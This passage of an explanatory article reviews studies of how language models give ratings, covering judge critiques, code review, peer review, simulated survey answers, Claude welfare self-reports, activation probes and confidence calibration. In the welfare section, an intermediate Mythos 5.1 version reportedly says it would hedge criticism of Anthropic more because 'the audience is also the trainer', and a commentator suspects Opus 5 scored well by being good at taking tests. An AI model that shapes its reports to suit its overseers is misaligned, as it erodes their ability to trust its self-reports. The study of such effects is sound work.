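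An entailment classifier, a smaller model trained to tell whether one text follows from another, can do the same job. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) applies one to judges that compare two responses, A and B. The classifier reads the critique and estimates how strongly it supports each of three statements: A is better, B is better, and they are equally good. If the estimates are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the critique implies a verdict for A, and a judge that chose B has contradicted itself. Self-consistency is the share of critiques that imply the judge's own verdict, averaged so that A, B and ties count equally.

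The classifier isn't given the judge's verdict, so the verdict can't influence how it interprets the critique. An auditor model given both might be more likely to find a connection between them. But if the critique states its conclusion outright ("Response A is better"), either kind of audit may show only that the judge gave the same conclusion twice.

### Effects of the scale and the order

Zhang and colleagues tested how the format of a judge's verdict affects its consistency with the judge's critique. They had two fairly small judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, evaluate medical and scientific answers written by two other models, for a total of eight settings. In seven of them, true/false verdicts matched the critiques better than scores from 0 to 10 did.

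Some of this difference is to be expected, because a critique that finds one required part missing settles a true/false verdict but not whether the score should be 6, 7 or 8. The auditor's tolerance for small differences only partly offsets this. The true/false judge also wrote its critique before its verdict, while the prompt for scores listed the score before the explanation.

A second comparison used only true/false verdicts and varied whether the critique came before or after the verdict. Critiques written after the verdict were more consistent with it, again in seven of eight settings. The 0–10 scores did worse in the first comparison even though their prompt also put the critique last, which seems to favor consistency, so the effect of the scale alone may be larger than that comparison suggests.

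The order effect isn't necessarily a sign of better judging. A model that has already written "true" will tend to continue with reasons for "true", which is also what we would see if it were writing the critique to fit the verdict. When the verdict comes first, the critique can't have influenced it. A judge that writes the critique first may list points on both sides before choosing, which leaves more room for a mismatch.

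The verdicts also changed. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that wrote the critique first, gave the verdict first, or wrote no critique, taking the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct verdict. Giving the verdict first was the most accurate format in five of the eight settings. They suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it. Giving the verdict first also made judges more lenient than writing the critique first, so they recognised more of the criteria that a response met but also accepted more that it didn't.

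A format whose scores match the critiques less closely can still be more useful for training. When Zhang and colleagues used the judges' verdicts as rewards to train small models, the less consistent 0–10 scale produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons. This is probably because it gave fewer responses the same reward, so the training had more differences to learn from.

### Contradictions in code review

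Code is a good test for judges because a program either meets its requirement or doesn't. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 1,400 short Python programs, half correct and half with a bug, and asked whether each program met its requirement. They used three prompts. The first requested only a yes or no, the second added an explanation, and the third added both an explanation and a corrected program.

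GPT-4o then labelled each explanation as consistent with the verdict, contradictory or unclear. A contradiction can take two forms: the model rejects the program while its explanation defends it, or it accepts the program while its explanation describes a defect. The models differed a good deal in which form was more common:

| Model | Contradictions | Rejected, but explanation favorable | Accepted, but explanation unfavorable |
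|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 93% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 12% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 27% | 73% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 28% | 72% |

The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a more even mix. If a team reads only the verdict, GPT-4o's contradictions mostly lead to unnecessary work on code that is acceptable according to its explanation. Gemini's are more dangerous because the team would accept code despite a defect described in the explanation.

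Jin and Chen report only counts, but they allow a rough estimate of the rates. Across the two prompts that asked for explanations, GPT-4o gave 63 contradictory or unclear explanations and Gemini gave 313. If every program had an explanation under both prompts, the rates would be about 2% and 11%. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the longest prompt asked for an explanation only after a "no". GPT-4o also audited its own explanations, which may have lowered its count.

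Wrong verdicts were far more common than contradictions. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict and 58.5% when it also had to explain. Its acceptance of buggy programs fell from 2.4% to zero. The explanation came after the verdict, so its text can't have caused the rise in rejections. The request for an explanation seems to have caused it, perhaps by making the model look for faults. On the same tasks, Gemini and Mistral rejected slightly fewer correct programs when they had to explain.

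Most explanations for these wrong rejections supported the verdict well enough. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of them by their main complaint. In 48.2%, the model claimed that the program's logic was faulty, often without giving an input that would make it fail. In another 14.1%, the model invented a requirement, which was still a coherent reason to reject the program.

A correct verdict can also come with a wrong critique. When the models rightly rejected buggy programs, their explanations described the symptom correctly in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the set of tasks, but identified the type of bug in only 38% to 75%. The symptom is probably easier to describe correctly, since "this gives the wrong output" is true of many bugs. A developer who relied on the explanation to repair the program could easily look for the wrong type of bug.

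Jin and Chen also tested the critiques by running the corrected programs that came with them. If the original program and the "correction" both passed the tests and behaved the same, the rejection was unnecessary, so they changed it to an acceptance. This reduced GPT-4o's wrong rejections on HumanEval from 70.7% to 23.2%, while wrong acceptances rose from zero to 1.8%. But the procedure also runs the original program against the benchmark's own tests. Much of the improvement may come from those tests, which many real code reviews lack.

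### Coherent critiques of wrong verdicts

*PRIMEAPE* provides the most direct evidence on whether a verdict is more believable when the critique matches it. Mikhailov and colleagues collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, on criteria such as relevance and truthfulness. Twelve judges compared the same pairs and wrote a short critique before each verdict.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most self-consistent judge, at 86.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, at 60.1%. Critiques written by people matched their writers' verdicts 82.7% of the time, so Gemini was about as consistent as people, as measured by the classifier. But only 58.3% of Gemini's critiques implied the verdict that people had given.

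When the judges' verdicts differed from people's, the critiques still implied the judge's verdict 65.8% of the time. Many critiques state a preference outright, so Mikhailov and colleagues repeated the analysis with such wording masked. For verdicts that differed from people's, the masked critiques implied the judge's verdict 59.0% of the time and the human verdict 22.5% of the time.

They also had people read 390 of the judges' critiques, in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the responses. These readers found the critiques of wrong verdicts even more coherent than the classifier had:

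| Verdict inferred from critiques of wrong verdicts | Human readers | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own, wrong verdict | 87% | 70% |
| The verdict that people had given | 2% | 14% |

A mismatch between critique and score may not be a useful warning that the verdict is wrong. The classifier rated critiques of correct verdicts as self-consistent more often than critiques of wrong ones (79.1% against 70.1%), but human readers found no such difference (84.7% against 86.6%), so much of the classifier's gap may come from its own errors. Its labels matched the readers' on 95% of Gemini's critiques but only 54% of Qwen3-32B's. Gemini may therefore rank first partly because its critiques are easier for the classifier to label correctly.

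The readers' figures allow a simple calculation. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time, and its critique matches its verdict in 84.7% of right cases and 86.6% of wrong ones. After seeing a match, the chance that the verdict is right is:

(0.70 × 0.847) ÷ (0.70 × 0.847 + 0.30 × 0.866) = 0.695

A match leaves the chance almost exactly where it was. Even with the classifier's figures, it rises only to about 72%.

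A judge model's critique and verdict can agree and both be wrong, because they usually depend on the same reading of the work. If the judge treats a false claim in response A as true, its critique will praise A's accuracy and its verdict will favor A. A clear contradiction shows that the critique or the verdict must be wrong, but it doesn't show which. Readers flagged reasoning that contradicted its own conclusion in only 1.8% of the critiques in this sample.

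The content of a critique may be more informative than whether it agrees with the verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues measured how much of people's written reasoning also appeared in the judges' critiques. The overlap scored 36 to 39 out of 100 when the verdict was right and 21 to 23 when it was wrong. But this check requires human reasons for the same comparison, and anyone who has those probably has the human verdict too.

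"Wrong" here means that the judge disagreed with one annotator, whose work a second person reviewed. Other people might well have sided with the judge on some pairs, especially on a criterion like naturalness, so some of these coherent critiques may be correct. But differences between annotators couldn't explain the results on code, where tests show which programs are correct.

### Ratings that barely separate papers

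Judges' scores can also cluster in a narrow range, as many confidence numbers do, so that a critique describing a fatal flaw gets nearly the same score as one asking for a clearer figure.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found this pattern in peer reviews. They had GPT-4o write complete reviews of 540 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. They used one human reviewer's rating as an indicator of each paper's quality, then compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of the other human reviewers. GPT-4o rated nearly all papers between 6 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 10, whatever their quality. One reviewer's rating is a noisy indicator, but the other human reviewers' ratings rose with it, so noise can't explain why GPT-4o's stayed flat.

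GPT-4o's ratings also exceeded the human ratings, by an average of 1.6 points for papers without detectable help from a language model and 2.2 points for papers with it. Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the difference between these two averages to paper quality, because the second group contained more weak papers, which GPT-4o overrated the most. GPT-4o's separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution hardly rose with quality either, and it rated its own confidence 4 almost every time.

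GPT-4o could be strict when it judged papers from their reviews. Sharma and colleagues gave it all the reviews of 230 papers and asked it to accept or reject each paper. It accepted only 44, all of them among the 107 that the conference had accepted. The leniency of its own reviews therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed reluctance to reject. GPT-4o may recognise a weak paper much more easily from other reviewers' assessments than from the paper itself.

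Ratings were less compressed in reviews that people wrote with a model's help. They were about 0.4 to 0.5 points above those of unaided reviewers for the weakest papers and about the same for stronger ones. The reviewers may have corrected the model's rating, or chosen the rating themselves and used the model only for the text.

Newer models do better, though their ratings are still coarse. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had three of them review 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. A third of the papers had been rejected, a third accepted as posters, and a third accepted as talks, which the conference reserves for a small number of papers. The scale ran from 0 to 10 in steps of two. The median ratings were:

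| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but no model's ratings distinguished talks from posters. None of the models gave a 0 or a 10. Only Gemini rated every group of papers higher than people did, while GPT-5.4 and Claude rated the talks lower.

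The published test statistics also indicate how well the ratings separate accepted from rejected papers. They fit a comparison of 100 accepted with 50 rejected papers, although the paper reports 200 and 100. Assuming the smaller numbers, the AUROC is about 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.92 for the human average. The human average has an advantage because it combines several reviewers' ratings and because the conference based its decisions partly on those same ratings.

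Neither study tried averaging all possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, as described earlier for confidence numbers. Doing so might separate some of the tied papers.

Neither study tested whether the weaknesses that the models wrote down separate strong from weak papers better than their ratings do. Sharma and colleagues analysed only the numbers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the written weaknesses into 14 themes and found that the models' reviews more often mentioned missing comparisons with other methods, while people's reviews more often mentioned computing costs. They did not check whether the themes differed between strong and weak papers. Their prompt also required at least one weakness for every paper, so counting weaknesses might not reveal much. A proper test would need ratings of how serious each weakness is, made without looking at the score.

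## Ratings without a right answer: survey opinions and reports of inner states

A rating of how much someone would like a new toothpaste, or of how a model feels about being retired, is an opinion or a self-report, so researchers can't score it for accuracy. They have nothing like the other reviewers' ratings available for a conference paper, or the test suite that shows whether a program works. Instead, they mostly use people's answers to the same survey or, for inner states, probes of the model's activations.

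### Three ways to get a rating from 1 to 5

Companies pay consumer panels to say how likely they would be to buy a planned product, usually on a Likert scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could stand in for these panels, using 57 surveys on personal care products with 9,300 human responses in total. Each prompt showed GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash the product and asked it to respond as a person of a given age, income and similar details.

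The simplest way to get a rating is to have the model reply with a single digit. Another way is to have the model write a short statement about whether it would buy the product, then, in a second call, instruct the same model to act as an expert on Likert ratings and convert the statement to a digit.

Semantic similarity rating converts the same written statements into ratings using an embedding model instead of a language model's judgement. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers (a vector), and texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The method compares the statement with five reference sentences, one for each point on the scale. The more similar a reference sentence is to the statement, the more probability its point receives.

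Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, gives one version of the calculation. The similarities usually fall within a narrow range, so this version first stretches them to run from 0 to 1:

stretched similarity = (similarity − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

probability = exp(stretched similarity ÷ 0.2) ÷ sum of the same term over all five points

Suppose a simulated consumer writes, "I'd probably try it if it isn't too expensive." With invented similarities, the calculation looks like this:

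| Reference sentence for | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Stretched similarity | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Probability | 0.5% | 0.9% | 5.9% | 72.0% | 20.6% |

The weighted average is 4.1, which rounds to 4. Without the stretching, each point would get about 20% and the average would be close to 3 for almost any statement.

The similarities don't always follow the order of the scale. One of Vera Pichardo's test responses begins, "Maybe. It depends on whether they have what I need." It was most similar to the reference sentence for 3, as it should be, but next most similar to the one for 1.

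### How well the ratings match people's

Maier and colleagues compared the models' ratings with people's in two ways. The first, distribution similarity, is 1 minus the largest gap between the two sets of cumulative shares. If 25% of people's ratings of a product and 90% of the model's are 3 or lower, and the gap is smaller everywhere else on the scale, the similarity is 1 − 0.65, or 0.35.

The second is whether the model and the panel prefer the same products. Average human ratings hardly differed between products (mean about 4.0, standard deviation 0.1), so even two halves of the same panel would not rank the products identically. The researchers therefore divided the correlation between model and panel by the correlation between two random halves of the panel, and called the result correlation attainment.

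| How the rating was obtained | GPT-4o: similarity | GPT-4o: attainment | Gemini: similarity | Gemini: attainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct digit | 0.26 | about 80% | 0.39 | about 80% |
| Text rated by a second call | 0.72 | 85% | 0.59 | 90% |
| Text matched to reference sentences | 0.88 | 90% | 0.80 | about 90% |

When asked for a digit, the models mostly wrote 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while most people chose 4 or 5. The models still ranked the products fairly well, because they tended to give their occasional 2s and 4s to the right ones. Confidence numbers showed the same pattern, with most of the ranking depending on a few rare values. Prompting the models to use the top of the scale made the distribution somewhat more realistic but the ranking worse.

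Maier and colleagues conclude that the unrealistic ratings come from asking for a digit, not from a basic limitation of the models. The comparison partly supports this, because the same models did much better when they wrote text first. But some of the improvement in the last row comes from converting the text to ratings. A direct rating puts each simulated consumer at a single point, while similarity rating spreads each statement over all five points. If every consumer wrote the sentence about the price, the survey would still show 21% fives and 6% threes, even though their answers were identical.

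The middle row avoids this problem because the second call also gives whole digits. In that case, however, the researchers had to include examples of which statements deserve which rating, because without them the ratings were as narrow as before. Besides writing the opinion down first, the model needed guidance on how people use the scale, much as comparing a hedge with a number requires a conversion table.

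Which way of converting the text is better depends on the measure. When Gemini rated how relevant a product was, the second call attained more of the possible correlation than similarity rating did (91% against 82%), but similarity rating had the more realistic distribution (0.81 against 0.62).

### Whose opinion the rating expresses

Comparing the models with people makes sense for a company that wants to predict what its customers will buy, but it can't show which format expresses a model's own view, because the models were answering as other people.

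In another experiment, the researchers removed the personal details from Gemini's prompt. Its ratings then matched the human distribution better, with a similarity of 0.91 and the same average of 4.0, but correlation attainment fell from 92% to 50%. Gemini now rated nearly everything highly, as the human panel did, but its ratings were much worse at predicting which products people liked more. It seems hard to defend calling these Gemini's most authentic ratings, as we would have to if resembling people were evidence of a model's own opinion.

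A model may also have no settled opinion for either the rating or the text to express. It has never used toothpaste, so a 3 is arguably a sensible rating for one. The free text may be more detailed because the model is good at writing what a customer would write. Maier and colleagues found that the models' statements were much richer than people's and included specific concerns about the products. That detail is useful to a company, but it isn't evidence that the model holds those concerns.

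### Fourfold compression of what?

Another possible problem with letting a model rate its own text is that the same biases could affect both the text and the rating. Vera Pichardo compares this to a student grading their own exam. To test for it, the study had Claude Haiku 4.5 write survey responses and then rate them, and compared the results with similarity ratings of the same kind of text.

In a pre-registered experiment with a sample of 345, the variance of the errors was 0.21 for the model's ratings and 0.87 for similarity ratings. The paper calls this variance compression. The compression was nearly the same when GPT-4o rated the text Claude had written, so Claude's familiarity with its own writing can't be the main cause.

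It would be easy to take this as another case of models crowding their ratings into the middle of the scale. But the figures describe how much the errors vary, and a rater can have a low error variance simply by being right. On the calibration cases, Claude gave exactly the expected rating 87% of the time. If its other ratings were all off by one point, equally often in each direction, its error variance would be 0.13. Similarity rating was exactly right about 67% of the time and within one point 91% of the time. If the remaining 9% were off by two points, its error variance would be:

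0.24 × 1² + 0.09 × 2² = 0.60

That is already more than four times 0.13. The calculation is only a rough check, because these accuracy figures come from a separate part of the study, but it suggests that much of the "compression" may be ordinary accuracy. The study also found that the model's errors leaned in one direction, which is more worrying. Variance doesn't capture this bias, since a rater who is always one point too high has an error variance of zero.

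The accuracy of similarity rating also depended heavily on the reference sentences. The rate of exact matches was 29 percentage points higher with everyday descriptions than with formal survey language, and it ranged from 33% to 90% across subject areas. Vera Pichardo recommends the method because it is independent of the model that wrote the text, but acknowledges that it is less accurate than asking a model.

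### Short and long answers about values

Researchers also often rely on short answers to study models' values. Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the value preferences that models show in short reactions with those they show in long, open-ended responses. They tested five open models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters and varied the number of arguments in the long responses.

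The preferences in short and long answers correlated only weakly. The preferences in long answers with different numbers of arguments correlated just as weakly with each other, so a model could favor one value when it gives two arguments and another when it gives five. Because the long answers didn't express a single set of values, we can't conclude that they reveal the model's real values and that the survey misses them.

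Some of the weak correlation may be measurement noise. Maier and colleagues corrected for such noise by dividing by the agreement between two halves of the human panel. A similar correction here would require asking each model the same question repeatedly in the same format. Extra training to align the models with human preferences made their values only modestly more consistent. Models that made more specific arguments for a value in their long answers tended to show a weaker preference for it, so a reader who judged the strength of a preference by the detail of the arguments could mistake a weak preference for a strong one.

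### How Claude rates its own situation

Anthropic also asks its models to rate themselves. For the Claude Opus 5 system card, automated interviewers questioned the model about its circumstances, such as its consciousness, its control over conversations and its eventual retirement. They started from 41 questions and ran about 25 interviews on each, varying their style, persona and follow-up questions. When a question concerned a potentially negative part of the model's situation, the model also rated its overall sentiment from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive), with 4 as neutral.

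The average was 4.66, between neutral and mildly positive. Anthropic sorted the model's most common hedges and reported how often each appeared. It did the same for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, which allows a comparison:

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-rated sentiment, 1 to 7 | 4.66 | 4.41 |
| Difference between positively and negatively leading interviewers | 0.58 | 0.69 |
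| Responses saying it can't introspect reliably | 96.9% | 89.8% |
| Responses saying training may explain its positive answers | 74.1% | 93.9% |
| Responses expressing uncertainty about conscious experience | 71.2% | 66.6% |

The 4.66 was the highest average Anthropic had measured in this way, but the differences between models are small. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4.38, and that gap of 0.28 is about half the difference an interviewer could make by asking leading questions. Mowshowitz adds in *Claude Opus 5*, his commentary on the card, that how a model interprets the scale, or how it wants to look, can affect its ratings more than its actual situation does, as with people. Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.2, whose welfare assessment "contained few surprises", according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

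The interviewers also asked for the probability that the model is a moral patient. Opus 5's average estimate was 41%, compared with 24% for Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model. That looks like a considerable change in how the model sees itself. But Anthropic attributes it to Opus 5 being more willing to say that moral patienthood may not require conscious experience. A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much this could matter:

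P(patient) = P(conscious) × P(patient if conscious) + P(not conscious) × P(patient if not conscious)

Suppose two models both rate their chance of being conscious at 25%, and their chance of being moral patients if they are conscious at 90%. The first rates its chance of being a moral patient without consciousness at 2%, so its total is 22.5% + 1.5% = 24%. The second rates that chance at 25%, so its total is 22.5% + 18.75%, or about 41%. The second total is higher because it rests on a different view of what makes something matter morally, not on new evidence about the model itself. A reader can learn this from the model's explanation but not from the 41%.

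The estimate also depended on what the model had read. In three further interviews, Anthropic's staff gave Opus 5 internal documents, technical papers and a draft of the card, and its estimates were between 15% and 35%. Anthropic suspects that Opus 5 anchored on Mythos 5's answers, which it may have seen in the Mythos 5 system card. Mythos 5.1 gave 25% to 35% in interviews of the same kind. The 41% is therefore the average under one set of conditions, and quoting it without them as Opus 5's belief would be misleading.

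### A positive rating and a warning about it

The rating of 4.66 is about the model's situation, while the warning is about how well the model can report on it, so the two don't conflict. But the warning affects how strong the rating is as evidence. Suppose someone thinks the model's situation is equally likely to be good or bad for it, if such terms apply. If the model would give a positive rating 90% of the time in a good situation and 30% of the time in a bad one, a positive rating raises the chance of a good situation to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If training has made it give a positive rating 90% of the time in both, the rating carries no information and the chance stays at 50%.

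Opus 5's two most common hedges are that it may introspect poorly and that training may have taught it to answer positively. Poor introspection could make a rating too high or too low, so it mainly calls for more uncertainty. The possible effect of training suggests that the rating is too high, which gives a reader who takes it seriously some reason to lower their estimate, though the model doesn't indicate by how much.

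Like a confidence of 95 on every answer, a hedge that appears in 97% of responses also can't show which responses to trust less.

Anthropic suggests that the warnings may appear because the training data contains more discussion of how training could invalidate such reports. It doesn't think they come from advanced self-awareness. It considers the concern valid but doesn't count the warnings as evidence that its training distorts the reports. Anthropic says it showed a draft of this part of the later card to three instances of Mythos 5.1, and all three objected.

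Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but it also applies to the positive ratings. If a model can learn from its training data to doubt its self-reports, it can also learn to describe its situation as mildly pleasant, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the warnings for this reason and accept the ratings. Mowshowitz reads the warnings as the model "telling you not to trust its self-reports" and agrees with them. He also suspects that Opus 5 did well on the welfare tests because it is good at taking tests.

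A model's answers may also depend on who reads them. Anthropic interviewed intermediate versions of Mythos 5.1 during training. In one answer, the model wrote that it would hedge its criticism of Anthropic more because "the audience is also the trainer".

### When the question changes the state

Researchers with access to a model's activations can check whether its ratings correspond to anything inside it. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) did this in *Don't Ask* for four affective states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight open models. To build a probe for wellbeing, for example, they had a model answer neutral questions while acting happy and while acting sad, and used the difference between its average activations in the two cases.

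Each model then had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. After every reply, the researchers asked a question such as "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" They removed the question and the rating before the conversation continued, so that earlier ratings couldn't influence later ones. They calculated each rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each.

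They read the probe mainly in the model's reply before the question, which reflects the state the rating is supposed to describe, and at the position after the question, just before the model writes its digit.

| Where the probe was read | Average association with the rating, by state | Model–state pairs with a significant positive link | Variance in ratings explained in those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
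| Reply before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 | 13 of 32 | 2.0% |
| Start of the answer to the question | 0.09 to 0.33 | 19 of 32 | 13.6% |

An association of 0.33 means that when the probe score was one standard deviation higher, the rating was on average a third of a standard deviation higher. The ratings matched the state after the question much better than the state before it. Still, 13.6% is modest, and it leaves out the 13 pairs without a significant positive link. Over the course of the conversations, the models rated themselves as increasingly happy, interested and focused, while the earlier probe readings for these three states fell.

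Martorell and Bianchi measured the effect of the rating question by comparing the probe readings after it with those at the same position after the user's real next message. The typical difference was 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the readings just as much, so the effect was not specific to questions about feelings. One possible explanation is that any request for a bare number changes what the model is about to write, and that the probes respond to this change.

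The ratings do seem to depend on the probed directions. When the researchers steered a model along a probe while it answered, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 pairs. Steering up rather than down changed the rating by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points on the ten-point scale. In the two models where they also tried random directions, only half the probes had a stronger effect than every random direction.

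But the ratings hardly distinguished one state from another. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own state in only 9 of 32 pairs, compared with the 8 expected from picking one of the four probes at random. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe but only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. The models' ratings of themselves were also related to their ratings of the user almost as closely as to their ratings of "the assistant", so the self-ratings may partly reflect the general mood of the conversation.

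The probes are imperfect too. They passed two tests. Steering along them changed the tone of the models' replies, and their scores rose when the models were told to act happier or more focused. But they may measure the feeling a text expresses, which need not be a state of the model apart from its text. Even in that case, the result shows that a model's happiness rating is a poor guide to how happy its last reply sounded.

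The stronger link after the question is also partly open to doubt. The model computes its digit from the activations at that point, so the probe may pick up the coming rating itself, as Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge. If so, 13.6% overestimates how well the rating tracks an affective state, but the 2.0% would be no higher.

The researchers tested models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, compressed to 4-bit form. Within that range, larger models' ratings tracked the earlier state no better than smaller models' ratings did. The researchers used one wording per state and didn't let the models reason before answering, whereas Anthropic's models give their ratings during an interview. The results are a good reason to want a probe reading from before the interview, but given these differences, they don't show that the 4.66 is meaningless.

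Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos* that emotion probes in Claude Mythos 5, a much larger model, showed more joy and tranquility, and less sadness and fear, when a question began with a greeting from Anthropic's welfare team. An interviewer who opens this way may therefore change the state they want to ask about.

Confidence ratings may be more likely than affective ratings to draw on a state the model was in before it was asked for a rating. In the DeepMind study, Gemma 3 27B had already assessed its answer before any request for a rating. Martorell and Bianchi included the same model in their study and found no strong evidence that affective ratings draw on the model's earlier state. When a model rates its confidence, it has just written the answer it is rating, and judging answers is useful for many tasks. It's much less clear that training would lead a model to keep a record of how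 happy it is.

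## Which says more about the model's epistemic state?

Confidence in factual answers is a better test case than happiness for comparing a model's numbers with its words, because factual answers can be checked. Which signal is better depends on whether they are measured against accuracy or later behaviour, and for accuracy it also depends on the model.

### Words and numbers against the answer key

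Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared three confidence signals in 80 models on MMLU-Pro. All three came from the same response. The prompt asked for a short explanation, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and it told the model to hedge if it was uncertain. The researchers then deleted the number and had a judge model, Llama 4 Maverick, score how certain the rest sounded. For the token probabilities, they averaged over the whole response:

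token confidence = exp(average log-probability of all tokens in the response)

Averaged over the models, hedges did best on both AUROC and ECE, by roughly 10% over the next best signal. The results for individual models are less uniform:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC: number | AUROC: hedges | AUROC: tokens | ECE: number | ECE: hedges | ECE: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25% | 0.526 | 0.763 | 0.570 | 0.663 | 0.356 | 0.579 |
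| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 0.712 | 0.732 | 0.572 | 0.320 | 0.299 | 0.363 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.074 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 0.755 | 0.747 | – | 0.119 | 0.118 | – |
| Grok 3 | 77% | 0.790 | 0.774 | 0.703 | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.164 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 85% | 0.776 | 0.741 | – | 0.055 | 0.094 | – |

The advantage of hedges over numeric ratings comes mostly from the weaker models. Numeric ratings ranked answers better than hedges only in models that answered more than three quarters of the questions correctly, and by at most 0.04.

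Part of the lead in small models is an artefact. Tao and colleagues found that these models often ignore the requested format or express no uncertainty. The judge gives such responses a low score, and they are usually wrong, so the high AUROC mostly reflects a failure to follow instructions.

The judge's ability to answer the questions itself may add to the effect. Llama 4 Maverick is given the question along with the explanation, and it answers 79% of the same questions correctly, so it could detect many of a small model's errors. The researchers checked the judge only on unverifiable statements, such as a claim that someone's boss owns a blue car. That check can show whether the judge interprets hedges correctly, but not whether it gives lower ratings to answers it detects as wrong.

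The average token probability mostly measures how predictable the explanation was, not how probable the chosen letter was, because most tokens in a response belong to the explanation. Repeated sampling avoids this problem. With ten further responses per question, the sampling consistency of Qwen3 32B had an AUROC of 0.817 and an ECE of 0.082, compared with 0.705 and 0.218 for its hedges and 0.689 and 0.228 for its numeric ratings.

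### A converter that doesn't know the answers

In their later study of hedging, Tao and colleagues used the small converter mentioned at the start instead of a judge model. The converter has much less factual knowledge to influence its readings. Its typical error on the test sentences was about 7 points out of 100, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 using the decisiveness prompt from the 2024 faithfulness study.

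However, these test sentences were unusually easy to score. The researchers collected five human ratings for each of 10,000 sentences and discarded ratings far from the average for the sentence's intended confidence level. This left only about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings, and the test set consisted of the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three. The converter's error is probably larger on phrases that readers interpret differently.

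They then tested ten models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. One prompt simply asked the question, another also told the model to hedge if uncertain, and a third asked for a confidence number. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the models, with the ECE in brackets:

| Model | Hedges, plain question | Hedges on request | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 (0.54) | 0.82 (0.20) | 0.49 (0.49) |
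| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 (0.70) | 0.71 (0.43) | 0.64 (0.72) |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.51 (0.30) | 0.70 (0.19) | 0.53 (0.46) |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 (0.48) | 0.81 (0.34) | 0.81 (0.29) |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 (0.61) | 0.80 (0.33) | 0.84 (0.36) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.47 (0.66) | 0.56 (0.63) | 0.73 (0.56) |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 (0.47) | 0.53 (0.47) | 0.72 (0.43) |

Whether hedges or numbers are more informative depends on the model and the questions. The hedges Claude Sonnet 4 wrote on request separated right from wrong answers well, while its numbers did no better than guessing. GPT-5 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Across all ten models, hedges separated right from wrong answers better in four, numbers did better in five, and the two tied in GPT-5 mini. On two easier question sets, though, GPT-5 mini's numbers did better than its hedges, scoring 0.74 to 0.60 on one and 0.79 to 0.67 on the other.

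Requested hedges had the lower ECE in seven of the ten models. The difficulty of SimpleQA gives them an advantage here. GPT-5 mini, for example, answers only about a fifth of the questions correctly, and almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence will improve its calibration.

Two features of the design make the AUROCs harder to compare. A refusal to answer counts as a confidence of zero, so a model can score well by refusing at the right times, however it hedges. Each prompt also produces a new answer, so the hedges and the numbers may be about different answers to the same question. The 80-model study avoids this problem by taking both from the same response.

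### Standing by an answer

A confidence rating might also predict what the model does next. Kumaran tested this with the commit-or-abstain design described at the start, using Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B without reasoning. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and a four-option version of SimpleQA.

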